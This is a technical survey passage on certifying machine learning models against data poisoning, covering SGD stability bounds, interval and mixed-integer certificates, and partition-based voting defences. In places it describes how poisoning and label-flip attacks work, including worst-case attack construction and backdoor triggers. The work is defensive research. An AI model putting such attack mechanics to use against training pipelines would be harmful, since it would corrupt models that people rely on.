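For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues use a step size that falls as 1/t. The product of the factors 1 + βc/t over T steps then grows roughly like T to the power βc, much slower than exponentially. They also use the random order of the examples, which means the chance that training meets the changed example within its first m steps is at most m/N. The two runs therefore usually stay identical for a long time, and the steps are already small when they separate. With these two arguments, the number of steps can grow slightly faster than the dataset before the guarantee of good performance on new data is lost.

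*Stability of SGD* (2021) largely settles whether these limits are loose. It gives matching upper and lower limits for non-convex losses, which improve on those of Hardt and colleagues over a wide range of training lengths. Together with earlier results, it essentially answers the question for all three kinds of loss. For some losses and datasets, the influence of one example does grow at these rates. But the lower limits come from specially built problems, and a particular model may be far more stable.

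Recent work extends the analysis to training under attack. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, consider k workers who each hold m examples and send gradients to a central server. Up to f of the workers misbehave. A poisoning worker corrupts its data before training and then follows the rules, while a Byzantine worker can send any message at any step, after seeing what the honest workers sent. The server protects itself by averaging only the k − f gradients that agree best. Boudou and colleagues then ask how much the model's loss can change when one honest example changes. For convex losses and poisoning workers, the limit is

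2αL²T × [f/(k − f) + 1/((k − f)m)]

They also construct a case that reaches this limit up to a constant factor, so an attack can cause growth in proportion to T. For strongly convex losses, the limit again does not depend on T.

Byzantine workers can do more harm than poisoned data. When at least a third of the workers misbehave, the term f/(k − f) becomes one of order √(f/(k − 2f)). Ignoring constants, with k = 15 workers of whom f = 7 misbehave, the first expression is 0.88 and the second is 2.6. Poisoned data can do less harm because the loss function restricts the gradients it can produce, and because the poisoner must commit to a dataset in advance.

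This matters for interval certificates because the arbitrary-substitution rule from the previous section has neither restriction. The attacker these certificates cover is therefore closer to a Byzantine worker than to someone who edits a dataset once. The numbers from Boudou and colleagues don't apply here, since they measure the effect of changing an honest example, but they show that a poisoner's extra powers can change the rate of growth and not only a constant.

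### Wider and deeper models

Each unit in a linear layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds the results. For example, if a unit has 100 inputs, each uncertain by ±s, and weights of size 0.1, some positive and some negative, the interval for its output is ±10s, since 100 × 0.1 = 10. Input errors with random signs would mostly cancel, typically leaving an output error of about ±s, since √100 × 0.1 = 1.

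An attacker who controls every input separately can push one unit's output to 10s, but the units cannot all reach their limits together because each needs a different pattern of input errors. The interval calculation for the next layer assumes that they can. Under that assumption, three such layers multiply the original uncertainty by 1,000, apart from what the ReLU units cut off.

Uncertain weights also widen the bound. Suppose the 100 inputs are known exactly and have size 1, but earlier poisoning has left each weight uncertain by ±0.01, a tenth of its size. The output is then uncertain by ±1, which is about its typical size, so the certifier can no longer determine whether the unit is on or off. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and weights of size 0.01, the typical output is still about 1, but the same 10% uncertainty in the weights makes it uncertain by ±10.

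The backward pass goes through the same weights in reverse, so the gradient intervals of the first layer include errors from both passes. Sosnin and colleagues (2024) note that both interval and CROWN bounds tend to weaken exponentially with depth.

Model size also affects how fast the parameter bounds widen at each step. Consider a linear model with k features, each equal to 1 or −1, trained on squared error. If the batch is balanced so that no two features are correlated, the average gradient for each parameter depends only on that parameter, and a clean training step multiplies any existing uncertainty in it by 1 − 2α. But the certifier bounds each example's gradient before averaging. The prediction on a single example depends on all k parameters, so if each parameter has an interval of width w, the prediction has an interval of width kw, and each entry of the gradient has an interval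 of width 2kw. Averaging these widths over the batch does not reduce them, so the step multiplies w by 1 + 2αk.

With a step size of 0.01, the true factor is 0.98 for any number of features, while the interval factor is 1.02 for one feature and 1.2 for ten. Over 50 steps, the interval calculation multiplies an early error by 2.7 in the one-feature model and by 9,100 in the ten-feature model. The true error falls by almost two thirds in both, so the entire effect of model size on the bound in this example is slack.

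Frozen weights have intervals of zero width, so the bound depends most on how much of the network the developer trains on untrusted data. For their largest image models, Sosnin and colleagues trained the convolutional layers beforehand and certified only the retraining of the final dense layers. Certificates based on voting, covered in a later section, depend on training length and network size only through the accuracy of the voting models.

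### The poisoning budget

If altering one example within the permitted limits can move an entry of its gradient by at most g, then altering n examples in a batch of b can move that entry of the average gradient by at most ng/b in either direction. The entry's range has a width of d = 2ng/b, and the step widens the parameter's range by α × d. Under arbitrary substitution with clipping at κ, g equals 2κ. This direct effect depends on the poisoned share of the batch, so 5 bad examples out of 100 have the same direct effect as 500 out of 10,000.

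The indirect effect comes through the parameters. One poisoned batch makes them uncertain, so the gradients of later examples are uncertain too, even if those examples are clean. In the one-parameter example, if the attacker poisons only the first of 100 batches, the first step produces a width of 0.1d. The 99 clean steps actually shrink this to about three millionths of d, but the interval calculation multiplies it by 1.1 at each step and ends at 1,250d.

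This result also shows how much slack comes from renewing the attacker's budget in every batch, as described in the previous section. Poisoning all 100 batches gave an interval width of 13,800d. If the certifier could assume that only one batch was poisoned, and which one, the bound would be 11 times tighter but still hundreds of millions of times too wide.

If the curvature h stayed fixed, the interval after T steps would have a width of

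(2ng / bh) × [(1 + αh)ᵀ − 1]

so doubling n would double the width. For comparison, the recursion of Hardt and colleagues, adapted to n altered examples in each batch and a convex loss, limits the true distance between the clean and poisoned parameters to 2αLnT/b. This too is proportional to n/b, but it grows only linearly with T.

In a neural network, the interval bound eventually grows faster than the poisoning budget. As the box widens, the certifier can no longer determine whether some ReLU units are on, and the uncertainty in a product grows faster than the uncertainty in its factors. If two numbers are each close to 1 and uncertain by ±0.1, the interval formula makes their product uncertain by ±0.21. If they are uncertain by ±1, as in the previous section's example, the product is uncertain by ±3, so ten times the input uncertainty produces about fourteen times the output uncertainty.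 This larger uncertainty carries over into the next training step.

When n is fixed, a larger batch dilutes the poison and reduces the number of steps in each pass through the data. Suppose the one-parameter model trains on 10,000 examples in batches of 100, which takes 100 steps. With batches of 200, the direct effect halves and the number of steps falls to 50, so the interval width drops from 13,800d to 58d, where d is still the value for the smaller batch. The clean model has practically reached its optimum in both cases. But if a fixed percentage of the whole dataset is poisoned and the examples are well mixed, a batch twice as large contains about twice as many poisoned examples. The larger batch then narrows the interval only by reducing the number of steps.

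### The household-electricity experiments

Sosnin and colleagues measured these effects on a regression task using household electricity consumption data, with about 2.05 million examples and 11 features per example. Their standard model had one hidden layer of 50 units. They trained it on squared error for one pass through the data in batches of 10,000, which took about 205 steps, with a step size that started at 0.02 and decayed. Throughout training, they tracked certified upper and lower bounds on the model's test error.

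The first experiments varied the poisoning budget (n per batch, ε and ν). Later experiments fixed it at n = 100, ε = 0.01 and ν = 0 and varied the model and its training.

| Change | Effect on the certified limits |
|---|---|
| Larger n, ε or ν | Looser |
| More units in the hidden layer | Looser |
| More layers | Looser |
| Larger batch, with n still 100 | Tighter |
| Larger step size | Loosen faster, while the model also learns faster |

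These results agree with the calculations above, but they don show how much of each effect is slack. Attacks that Sosnin and colleagues ran on the same task provide a partial check. At every step, they picked 2,000 examples from the batch at random and shifted their features by up to 0.02 to push two chosen parameters in a given direction. The poisoned runs stayed close to the clean one, well inside the certified boxes. Because they chose the examples at random, a better attack might have moved the parameters further.

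The decaying step size, which the paper gives as 0.02/(1 + 0.2t), probably helped a lot to keep the bounds usable. If t counts training steps, the step sizes add up to about 0.38 over the whole run, compared with 4.1 at a constant 0.02. For a loss with curvature 1, interval arithmetic would magnify an early error by a factor of at most 1.5, instead of 58.

At the largest budget, n = 10,000, the attacker can alter every example in every batch, and so the entire dataset, yet Sosnin and colleagues (2025) describe the bound as still non-vacuous. Squared error has no maximum, so the natural comparison is with a model that always predicts the average. The bound can remain non-vacuous because the direct effect depends on how far the attacker can move each example as well as on how many examples the attacker can move.

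If a model predicts a single number θ for every household and an attacker can change every label y by up to 0.01, each gradient, 2(θ − y), moves by at most 0.02, and so does the batch average. With gradients clipped at κ = 1, this is also the most an attacker could move the average by replacing 1% of the batch with arbitrary examples.

Two sources of slack also disappear when n equals the batch size. The interval rule normally picks a different set of worst examples for each parameter, but here every set contains the whole batch. Each example also appears only once in a single pass, so an attacker who can alter all of every batch has exactly the same power as one who can alter the whole dataset. The bound for n = 10,000 is wider than the bound for n = 100, but it describes its attacker more accurately. It does not cover an attacker who moves even one example further than the permitted ε or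 ν.

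## Exact solutions on small and simple models, and what they reveal about the slack

The electricity experiments show that the certified limits widen, but not how much of that widening an attacker could cause. On a small enough problem, a solver can find the true worst case, and the slack is the difference between it and the certified limit.

### Training as a single optimisation problem

A mixed-integer program consists of unknown numbers, some of which must be whole, a set of constraints on them, and a quantity to maximise. In a quadratic program of the kind used here, the constraints may multiply two unknowns together. Sosnin and colleagues (2026) write the attack, the training run and the final test as one such program:

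- Every training example i has a switch sᵢ, which is 1 if the attacker alters the example and 0 if not. The switches may add up to at most n. Each feature must stay within ε × sᵢ of its clean value, so a switch at 0 forces the clean value.
- Each layer of the forward pass is an equation. Both the weights and the activations are unknown, so these equations contain products of unknowns.
- Each ReLU unit has a switch a, which is 1 when the unit is on. If its input u lies between known limits l and h, the output z must satisfy z ≥ 0, z ≥ u, z ≤ h × a and z ≤ u − l × (1 − a). With a = 1 this leaves only z = u, and with a = 0 only z = 0.
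- The backward pass uses the same switches, so a unit cannot be on in the forward pass and off in the backward pass.
- The parameter update is an equation for every parameter at every step.
- One more switch per test example records the prediction, and the quantity to maximise is the number of errors.

The exact formulation removes the sources of slack described in the earlier sections. Each quantity is the same variable wherever it appears, so x − x is 0. The switches sᵢ are also the same for every parameter and every step, so the attacker cannot choose different training points for different parameters or get a new budget with each batch.

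Solvers solve such programs by branch and bound. They first let the switches take fractional values and replace the products with looser constraints, which gives an easier problem whose maximum is at least as high as the true one. Then they pick a switch, set it to 0 in one branch and 1 in the other, and repeat. The highest maximum among the open branches, called the dual bound, is a certificate because no permitted attack can exceed it. A feasible solution is a set of values that satisfies all the original constraints. It is an attack because it describes a permitted dataset and the model that training on it would produce. If the best attack found so far causes 6 errors and the dual bound is 9, the true worst case is between 6 and 9, and the solver can discard every branch whose maximum is 6 or less.

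The dual bound falls faster when the limits l and h are tighter. Suppose a unit's input is 0 and the solver has relaxed its switch to 0.5. With limits of −1 and 1, the output can be as high as 0.5, but with limits of −100 and 100 it can reach 50. The solver usually gets these limits from interval arithmetic, so loose intervals slow it down but don't change the final answer.

Finding the attack and proving the limit are also separate problems. On a task with 80 iris flowers, 8 of which the attacker could replace, Sosnin and colleagues found that tighter limits sped up certification but hardly helped the search for an attack. To improve the search, they added a procedure that swaps poisoned and clean examples and retrains many candidate models in parallel.

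### Measuring the slack on half-moons

The half-moons model from the 2025 paper is small enough to compare the methods directly, with ten parameters, 128 training points and one permitted label flip. Sosnin and colleagues trained this support vector machine, a linear classifier that uses the hinge loss, on 14 batches. For each parameter, the solver looked for the lowest and highest possible final value, with a time limit of an hour per problem.

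| Method | Total width, one step at a time | Total width, all 14 steps together |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 (2.2 s) | – |
| Switches and products both relaxed | 311.3 (66 s) | 207.7 (157 s) |
| Only switches relaxed | 296.4 (74 min) | 201.9 (9.2 h) |
| Only products relaxed | 207.5 (6 min) | 16.6 (2.5 h) |
| Exact | 198.5 (5 min) | 15.3 (54 min) |

The interval bound has 324 units of slack. Solving each step exactly removes 141 of them, or 44%, and linking the steps removes the other 183. Discarding dependencies between steps therefore caused slightly more than half of the slack. The difference is larger in ratios, since solving each step exactly makes the bound 1.7 times tighter and linking the steps makes it a further 13 times tighter.

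However, the split depends on the order in which the two improvements are made. A program that links all 14 steps but relaxes everything within them still gives a width of 207.7. Either improvement alone leaves a width of about 200, while both together reduce it to 15.3.

A certifier that works one step at a time passes only a box of parameter ranges to the next step, so it loses information about which combinations of parameters can occur and which label the attacker has already flipped. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two losses.

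In a linked program, relaxing the switches loosens the bound far more than relaxing the products. Relaxing the products raises it only from 15.3 to 16.6, while relaxing the switches raises it to 201.9. Fractional switches let an attacker who may flip one label spread that flip across a hundred labels, a hundredth each, and they let the hinge loss be partly on. The one-hour limit may have inflated the 201.9, because a solver stopped early returns a valid but looser bound.

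Solving the steps in groups took longer than solving the full problem at once. Groups of three, five and seven steps took between 15 and 19 hours and gave exact-method widths of 79.0, 52.2 and 65.1. The full problem was probably faster because it starts from known parameter values and has only 128 possible flips, whereas each group after the first starts from a box of infinitely many possible parameter values.

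For a single flip, one can train all 128 poisoned models. A solver becomes worthwhile when there are too many permitted datasets to train a model on each.

Exact limits on each parameter still form a box, but the solver can avoid the resulting slack by bounding the combination of parameters that determines the prediction. In the two-parameter example from the section on single steps, a program that minimises θ₁ + θ₂ directly raises the lower bound from the box's 1.6 to 1.8, which is enough to certify the prediction. The 2026 method includes the test predictions in the program, so it needs no box.

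### MIBP-Cert: exact steps with a box in between

MIBP-Cert (Lorenz et al., NeurIPS 2025) solves each training step exactly, then encloses the result in a new box that gives each parameter a lower and an upper bound. Finding these bounds takes two optimisation problems per parameter at every step.

MIBP-Cert improves the bounds most in the parameter update. In the earlier example with loss θ²/2, it finds the true range after a clean step, so the bounds can shrink during training. Lorenz and colleagues argue that this keeps certified training stable when the loss is convex, since every individual run then moves towards its optimum. They saw no divergence in their experiments.

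With several parameters, though, the box can still grow even for a convex loss. Take a linear model with ten features of equal scale and a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, trained on half the squared error with a step size of 0.1. Suppose earlier poisoning has left every parameter uncertain by ±1 and all later data are clean. One step turns each parameter into 0.9 times its old value minus 0.05 times each of the other nine, so its exact range is ±(0.9 + 0.45) = ±1.35. Each later step starts from the box the previous step produced, so the range reaches ±404 after 20 steps. Real training from any point in the original box would end within ±0.65. Plain intervals give an even wider range than the box, ±6,400 or more.

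Lorenz and colleagues compared MIBP-Cert with FullCert on small datasets, using a two-layer network and assuming an attacker who can shift every feature of every training example.

| Dataset | Permitted shift | FullCert | MIBP-Cert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-moons | 0.0001 | 83.9% | 83.3% |
| Two-moons | 0.001 | 82.2% | 82.0% |
| Two-moons | 0.01 | 71.5% | 81.4% |
| Iris, two species | 0.1 | 88% | 100% |
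| Iris, two species | 0.2 | 76% | 92% |
| Iris, two species | 0.3 | 20% | 40% |
| Iris, three species | 0.01 | 68% | 72% |
| Iris, three species | 0.02 | 64% | 68% |
| Breast cancer | 0.001 | 83% | 94% |
| Breast cancer | 0.01 | 38% | 51% |

On two-moons, the exact steps make no difference at small budgets, where intervals lose little. At the largest budget, they gain ten points. The Iris test sets contain only 25 flowers, so each four-point gain with three species represents one flower. The breast-cancer result is more convincing because it is based on 100 test cases.

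Lorenz and colleagues also report that MIBP-Cert's results on two-moons vary much less between runs than FullCert's. At the largest shift, they give a standard deviation of 0.06 for MIBP-Cert and 11.2 for FullCert. But the 0.06 may be a fraction rather than a percentage, in which case it means 6 percentage points and FullCert's standard deviation is only about twice as large.

The drop on breast cancer, from 95% without an attack to 51%, remains hard to interpret. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the lower certified accuracy at larger shifts to the dataset's 30 features, which give the attacker more control. But the box between steps also adds slack, and without a matching attack nobody can tell how much of the drop an attacker could actually cause.

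The constraints can also describe attackers and data errors that a single limit ε cannot, such as health survey respondents who overstate how well they are.

### Exact answers for linear models

The 2026 method uses no box, so it has no slack when the solver finishes, but Sosnin and colleagues demonstrate it only on models with a single linear layer and datasets of at most 320 training examples. On half-moons with 100 training points, the solver proved within an hour that it had found the worst attack for fewer than six label flips.

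Sosnin and colleagues found that the earlier incomplete methods certified 0% of the test examples in every setting they tried. Where the solver finished, the entire gap between that 0% and the exact figure is slack in the older proofs. They attribute the 0% result to the small datasets, in which one poisoned example makes up a large share of a batch. Some of the damage was real, however, since a few well-chosen flips moved the half-moons decision boundary a long way and caused many errors.

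Exact solutions also show what the worst attack looks like. In a regression task on diabetes progression, the attacker could move 50 of the 320 labels by up to 0.5 and wanted to keep the training loss high throughout the run. The optimal attack made the loss swing up and down instead of settling.

### What exactness costs

For a network with m layers of k units, trained for T steps on batches of b examples, the number of ReLU switches is proportional to m × k × b × T. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST digits in batches of 100 takes 600 steps, so a network with a single hidden layer of 100 units would need 6 million switches. In the worst case, each additional switch doubles the solver's work. The program also needs a new copy of every weight at every step, and the number of copies grows with k².

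Replacing the products with linear constraints makes each constraint easier to handle but the program larger, because every weight needs a separate product variable for every example in the batch. Cross-entropy also has no exact encoding, unlike the hinge loss and squared error.

MIBP-Cert avoids the growth with T by solving one step at a time, but Lorenz and colleagues still measured steep increases with network size:

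| Network | Parameters | Time per pass through the data |
|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 5 units | 27 | 0.75 s |
| 2 layers of 10 units | 52 | 1.24 s |
| 2 layers of 20 units | 102 | 4.79 s |
| 2 layers of 30 units | 152 | 27.7 s |
| 4 layers of 5 units | 87 | 6.24 s |
| 6 layers of 5 units | 147 | 22.1 s |

A larger poisoning budget also slows the solver, because it leaves more units that could be either on or off. With batches of 100, the solver explored 116 branches in the first two steps when the attacker could shift features by up to 0.01, and 174,552 when the limit was 0.1.

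Better software will help, but there are theoretical reasons to expect exact certification to remain computationally demanding. Lorenz and colleagues conclude from a 2023 result by Samuele Marro and Michele Lombardi that tight bounds on a trained network are Σ₂ᵖ-hard to compute. Researchers believe such problems are harder than NP-complete ones.

Exact robustness is hard to compute even for linear classifiers. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) study the smallest number of label flips after which some linear classifier fits every training label and also gives a chosen test point the label the attacker wants. They prove that deciding whether this number is below a given threshold is NP-complete.

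The proof turns a hard problem, vertex cover, into a poisoning problem. Vertex cover means finding a small set of nodes in a network such that every link has at least one end in the set. The proof starts with a classifier that adds up weighted features and has no constant term. Each node becomes a training point with a single feature, unique to that node, and the label −1. Each link becomes a point with the features of its two ends plus one extra feature, shared by all links, and the label +1. The test point has only the extra feature, and the attacker wants it labelled −1. The extra feature's weight must then be negative, so a link can keep its label only if at least one of its ends has a positive weight. That end's label must have been flipped to +1. The attacker could flip the link's label instead, but flipping the label of one of its ends takes no more flips. The attack with the fewest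 flips therefore flips the labels of the nodes in a smallest vertex cover.

Gupta and colleagues allow a constant term, but their construction then fails, because weights of 0.9 and a constant of −1 fit every label and the attacker's target without any flips. The theorem still holds, because a small change repairs the proof. If the dataset also contains more all-zero points labelled +1 than there are nodes, the constant cannot be negative.

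NP-completeness concerns the hardest datasets, and ordinary ones may be easier. Gupta and colleagues therefore compute lower and upper limits on the number of label flips the attacker needs. For the lower limit, they split the training data into small parts, solve each part exactly and add up the flips. The total is valid because the best classifier for the whole dataset is also a candidate for each part, but it is loose because the solution for each part can use a different classifier. For the upper limit, they add many copies of the test point with the attacker's label, train on the result and count how many original labels the classifier gets wrong.

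On census data with 80,136 training examples, the lower limit averaged 87 flips and the upper limit 2,542. The median lower limit was 0, although it exceeded 500 for 5% of test points. The average lower limit exceeded 10 on only three of the 15 datasets. In many cases the parts were probably too small. A linear classifier with 768 features can usually fit any labels on a few hundred points, so the attacker would not have to flip any labels in a part of that size.

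A high lower limit also doesn't certify a trained model, because the limit assumes that the final classifier fits every poisoned label. Real linear classifiers often misclassify some of their training data, and such a classifier may give the test point the attacker's label after fewer flips than the limit, or after none.

### Linear models after outlier removal

If the loss is convex and training runs to the optimum, the result doesn't depend on the individual training steps, so a proof can ignore them. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) used this to bound the damage to linear classifiers long before anyone propagated interval bounds through training.

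Their attacker adds poisoned points amounting to a share q of the clean data. The defender discards every point outside a permitted region and trains on the rest. For any parameters θ that the defender could have chosen,

loss on clean data after the attack ≤ (average clean loss at θ) + q × (highest loss at θ of any point in the region)

This holds because training minimises the total loss, so the trained model's total cannot exceed that of θ, and θ's loss on any poisoned point is at most its loss on the worst point in the region. Losses are never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean data alone cannot exceed its total.

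A short algorithm then searches for the θ with the lowest limit. It finds the highest-loss point in the region, moves θ to reduce the right-hand side, and repeats. The points it collects form an attack. As their number grows, the total loss this attack causes approaches the bound.

The result bounds test performance only if the loss on the clean training data is close to the loss on new data and discarding the clean outliers hardly affects the model. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore call their bounds approximate. They recommend using the bounds to compare defences during design, because the calculation needs clean data.

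One defence removes points too far from the centre of their class. It was tested on MNIST digits 1 and 7 and on photographs of dogs and fish, with added poison amounting to 30% of the clean data. None of the attacks tried pushed the error above 4%, while the certified limits were 7% and 10%. Some of the gap comes from converting loss into errors. A misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so an average loss of 0.07 means an error rate of at most 7%. Correct predictions close to the boundary also add to the loss, so the actual error rate can be lower.

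On film reviews, by contrast, 3% poisoned data raised the error from 12% to 23%. The dataset has 89,527 distinct words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, which gives an attacker many options within the permitted region. The gap between attack and bound was also wide, because the bound allows fractional word counts, while the attack has to round them to whole numbers, as in a real review.

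All these figures assume that the defender knows the true class centres. When the defender estimated them from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison shifted the estimates and raised the error on the digits to 40%. The 7% limit applies only to the defence that uses the true centres, which no real defender could deploy. With up to 5% poison, the defence that uses estimated centres still had a low certified loss on the digits.

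### Very wide networks

Neural networks don't have convex losses, but very wide ones behave almost as if they did. The neural tangent kernel, Q, measures how strongly training on one example affects the output for another. For examples i and j, it is the dot product of the gradients of the network's output on each, averaged over random starting values. With infinitely wide layers, a network trained on the hinge loss with a penalty on large output weights makes the same predictions as a support vector machine that uses this kernel:

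prediction for test point t = sign of the sum over i of yᵢ αᵢ Q(t, i)

Here yᵢ is the label of training example i, +1 or −1, and αᵢ is a weight between 0 and a constant C.

*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2024) builds an exact certificate on this equivalence. The weights αᵢ solve a convex problem, so a set of equations and inequalities describes the optimum completely. The mixed-integer program uses these conditions in place of the training steps. Every product in the program involves a label or a switch with two possible values, so linear constraints can express it exactly. The program needs three switches per labelled example, regardless of the network's width, depth or training time.

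The method can still handle only a few hundred labelled examples at most, so Sabanayagam and colleagues applied it to graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph and often have few labels to learn from. On a two-class version of the Cora-ML citation network, with 20 labelled papers, the attacker could flip one label. The most robust architecture had a certified accuracy of 79.1%, another graph network had 52.8%, and an ordinary network that ignored the citations had 22.7%. Because the certificate is exact, these are differences in robustness, at least for infinitely wide networks, whereas differences under an incomplete certificate might only mean that the proof suits some architectures better than others.

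The experiments also show how much slack comes from certifying test points one by one. With four flipped labels, this method certified no predictions for any graph network. When Sabanayagam and colleagues certified the whole test set jointly, more than 40% of predictions were certifiably stable for every architecture they compared. The joint certificate needs one more binary variable per test point.

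*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (2024) used the same approach earlier for other attacks, namely changes to features and backdoor triggers. According to Sabanayagam and colleagues, that earlier method is not exact.

Mohgaonkar and colleagues removed the restriction to small datasets for label flips. If C is small enough, every αᵢ equals C whatever the labels are, and the prediction becomes a weighted vote among the training examples. The worst attack then flips the labels that contribute most to the winning side. Suppose five examples contribute 3, 3, 2, 1 and −2 to that side, a total of 7. Flipping a label reverses its contribution, so flipping the first leaves 1 and flipping the second as well leaves −5. Changing the prediction therefore takes at least two flips. Sorting the contributions takes little time even for tens of thousands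 of examples.

On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, some predictions stayed certified for up to 1,000 flipped labels, or 2% of the total. The small C trades some accuracy on clean data for robustness, although Mohgaonkar and colleagues found that accuracy remained competitive. The certified part of the model was simple, with one hidden layer and no ReLU or other nonlinear function. Its inputs were features that a separate network had extracted from the images without using labels.

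Real networks have finite width, so the kernel machine only approximates them. With high probability, the output of a network whose narrowest layer has w units differs from the kernel machine's by at most ln(w)/√w times a constant that depends on the model. The factor ln(w)/√w is 0.46 for 100 units, 0.09 for 10,000 and 0.014 for a million, so a hundredfold increase in width reduces it only five- to sevenfold. To certify an actual network, a developer would have to require that the kernel machine's score stay further from zero than this possible error, and some robust predictions would fail this stricter test. Without such a margin, the certificate is exact for the infinitely wide network but could be wrong for the real one.

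### Nearest neighbours and decision trees

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no training steps to bound, because it just stores the data and labels a new point by majority vote among the k closest examples. Suppose k = 15 and the vote is 12 to 3. Four flipped labels leave it at 8 to 7, and a fifth reverses it, so the certified radius is exactly 4. The radius is also 4 if an attacker can replace stored examples with arbitrary ones. Each replacement can remove at most one vote from the winner and add at most one to the runner-up, and an attacker can achieve this by placing the new example right next to the test point. Jinyuan Jia and colleagues developed certificates for nearest neighbours against poisoning and backdoors in 2022.

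Decision trees fall in between. A tree classifies an input through a series of tests, and training picks each test by counting how well it separates the classes. Altering a few examples changes these counts only slightly, so a test chosen by a wide margin stays in place. If every test on the way to a leaf is safe in this sense and the leaf holds 40 examples of one class and 10 of another, flipping 14 labels cannot change its prediction. When two tests are nearly tied, however, the proof has to cover both possible trees, and the number of cases can double at each level. Samuel Drews and colleagues published a method for proving the robustness of decision trees to poisoning in 2020. It groups many possible training sets together instead of listing them, which keeps the proof sound but reintroduces some slack.

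## Voting among separately trained models

The certificate for nearest neighbours is simple because each stored example casts at most one vote. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) extends this idea to neural networks. It splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each, and combines their predictions by vote. A poisoned example can influence only the model trained on it, so the proof only requires counting votes.

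### From the vote gap to the certified radius

The method has three steps:

- A hash function turns every training example into a whole number, and the remainder after division by k assigns the example to one of k parts. For images, Levine and Feizi simply add up the pixel values.
- The developer trains one base model on each part.
- Given a new input, every base model votes for a class. The class with the most votes wins, and in a tie the class with the lower number wins.

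An example's part depends only on the example itself. Adding or deleting an example therefore changes one part and leaves the others exactly as they were, so at most one base model changes. At worst, that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. Hence

certified radius = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up) / 2, rounded down

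If the runner-up would win a tie, the gap counts as one vote smaller.

Suppose 200 base models vote 140 to 60. The gap is 80, so 40 insertions or deletions can at most produce a tie at 100 votes each. The radius is 40 if the original winner also wins ties, and 39 if not. Replacing an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the new example may fall in a different part. The radius therefore covers at most 20 replacements. No radius can exceed k/2, and reaching k/2 requires a unanimous vote.

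The proof holds for any number of training steps, any architecture and any loss function. These choices matter only because they affect how the base models vote. Training must be deterministic, however, so that an unchanged part always produces the same model. Levine and Feizi ensure this by sorting the examples within each part and fixing the random seed. The proof also handles deletions without difficulty, unlike interval certificates for a fixed data order.

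The radius also applies when the training data is already poisoned. A developer can compute it from the votes of the models trained on that data. If a prediction has a radius of 40 and the attacker made at most 40 insertions or deletions, clean data would have given the same prediction.

The certificate also covers backdoors. For an input that carries a trigger, it proves that the poison did not change the answer. But as *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Wang and Feizi, 2023) points out, the trigger might mislead even models trained on clean data.

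### The cost of small training sets

Each base model is trained on only 1/k of the data. Levine and Feizi measured the effect on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a 43-class dataset of German traffic signs. The last column gives the number of insertions or deletions at which certified accuracy is still 50%.

| Dataset | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one base model | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
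|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 784 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 392 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

With 3,000 parts, an MNIST base model learns from about two images of each digit. It is right only half the time, but different models make different mistakes, so the vote is right 93% of the time. CIFAR-10's photographs of animals and vehicles vary much more than handwritten digits, and a model trained on 50 of them does little better than chance. The developer therefore has to use few parts, which limits the radius. The certificate covers 0.85% of the MNIST training set but only 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set.

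Splitting the training data into more parts can even reduce the radius. On CIFAR-10, the radius is 9 with 50 models, which requires a lead of at least 18 votes, or 36% of the total. With 250 models, the radius drops to 5, which requires a lead of at least 10 votes, or 4%. The radius dropped because the lead shrank ninefold as a share of the vote, while the number of models grew only fivefold.

Wang and Feizi tested voting on a larger dataset, ImageNet reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes. A single network had an accuracy of 52.5%. Voting reduced this to 35.9% with three parts and 18.3% with 16. Voting with 16 parts can certify at most eight insertions among the 1.28 million training images. Accuracy fell less, from 97.0% to 83.2%, when a prediction counted as correct if the right class was among the top 100.

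One suggested rule of thumb for choosing k is to divide the size of the dataset by the number of examples a model needs to reach the desired accuracy. A developer can check a value of k with little compute by training a single base model on 1/k of the data. Voting is usually more accurate than that model, but it is still inaccurate if the model is poor. With 16 parts, for example, a base model had an accuracy of 10.9%, and the vote had an accuracy of 18.3%.

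Computing time need not be a large obstacle. Wang and Feizi divided the width of each base model by √k because small training sets do not need large networks. Total training time fell from 5.3 hours for the single network to 2.9 hours for 16 models. Classifying the 50,000 validation images took longer, 78 seconds instead of 14.

Voting loses much less accuracy if the attacker can change only labels, because every base model can then safely learn from all the images without their labels. Levine and Feizi first learned general image features from the unlabelled CIFAR-10 images, then trained 1,000 simple classifiers on 50 labels each. These base models had an accuracy of 75.8%, the vote reached 89.0%, and for half of the test images, the vote tolerated 392 flipped labels. Ordinary partitioning loses accuracy on CIFAR-10 mostly because each model has to learn image features from a small sample.

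In a specialised version for the MNIST digits 1 and 7, every correctly classified test image, 95.5% of the total, stayed correctly classified with 5,952 of the 13,007 labels flipped. No method could tolerate many more flips, because once half of the labels are wrong, they no longer reveal which group of images is which digit.

### How much damage one poisoned example can do

The bound is loose because it assumes that one poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of a base model. A proof that uses only the votes has to assume this. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) points out that, under this assumption, the vote count gives the best possible bound for each prediction. A tighter certificate needs information about the base models.

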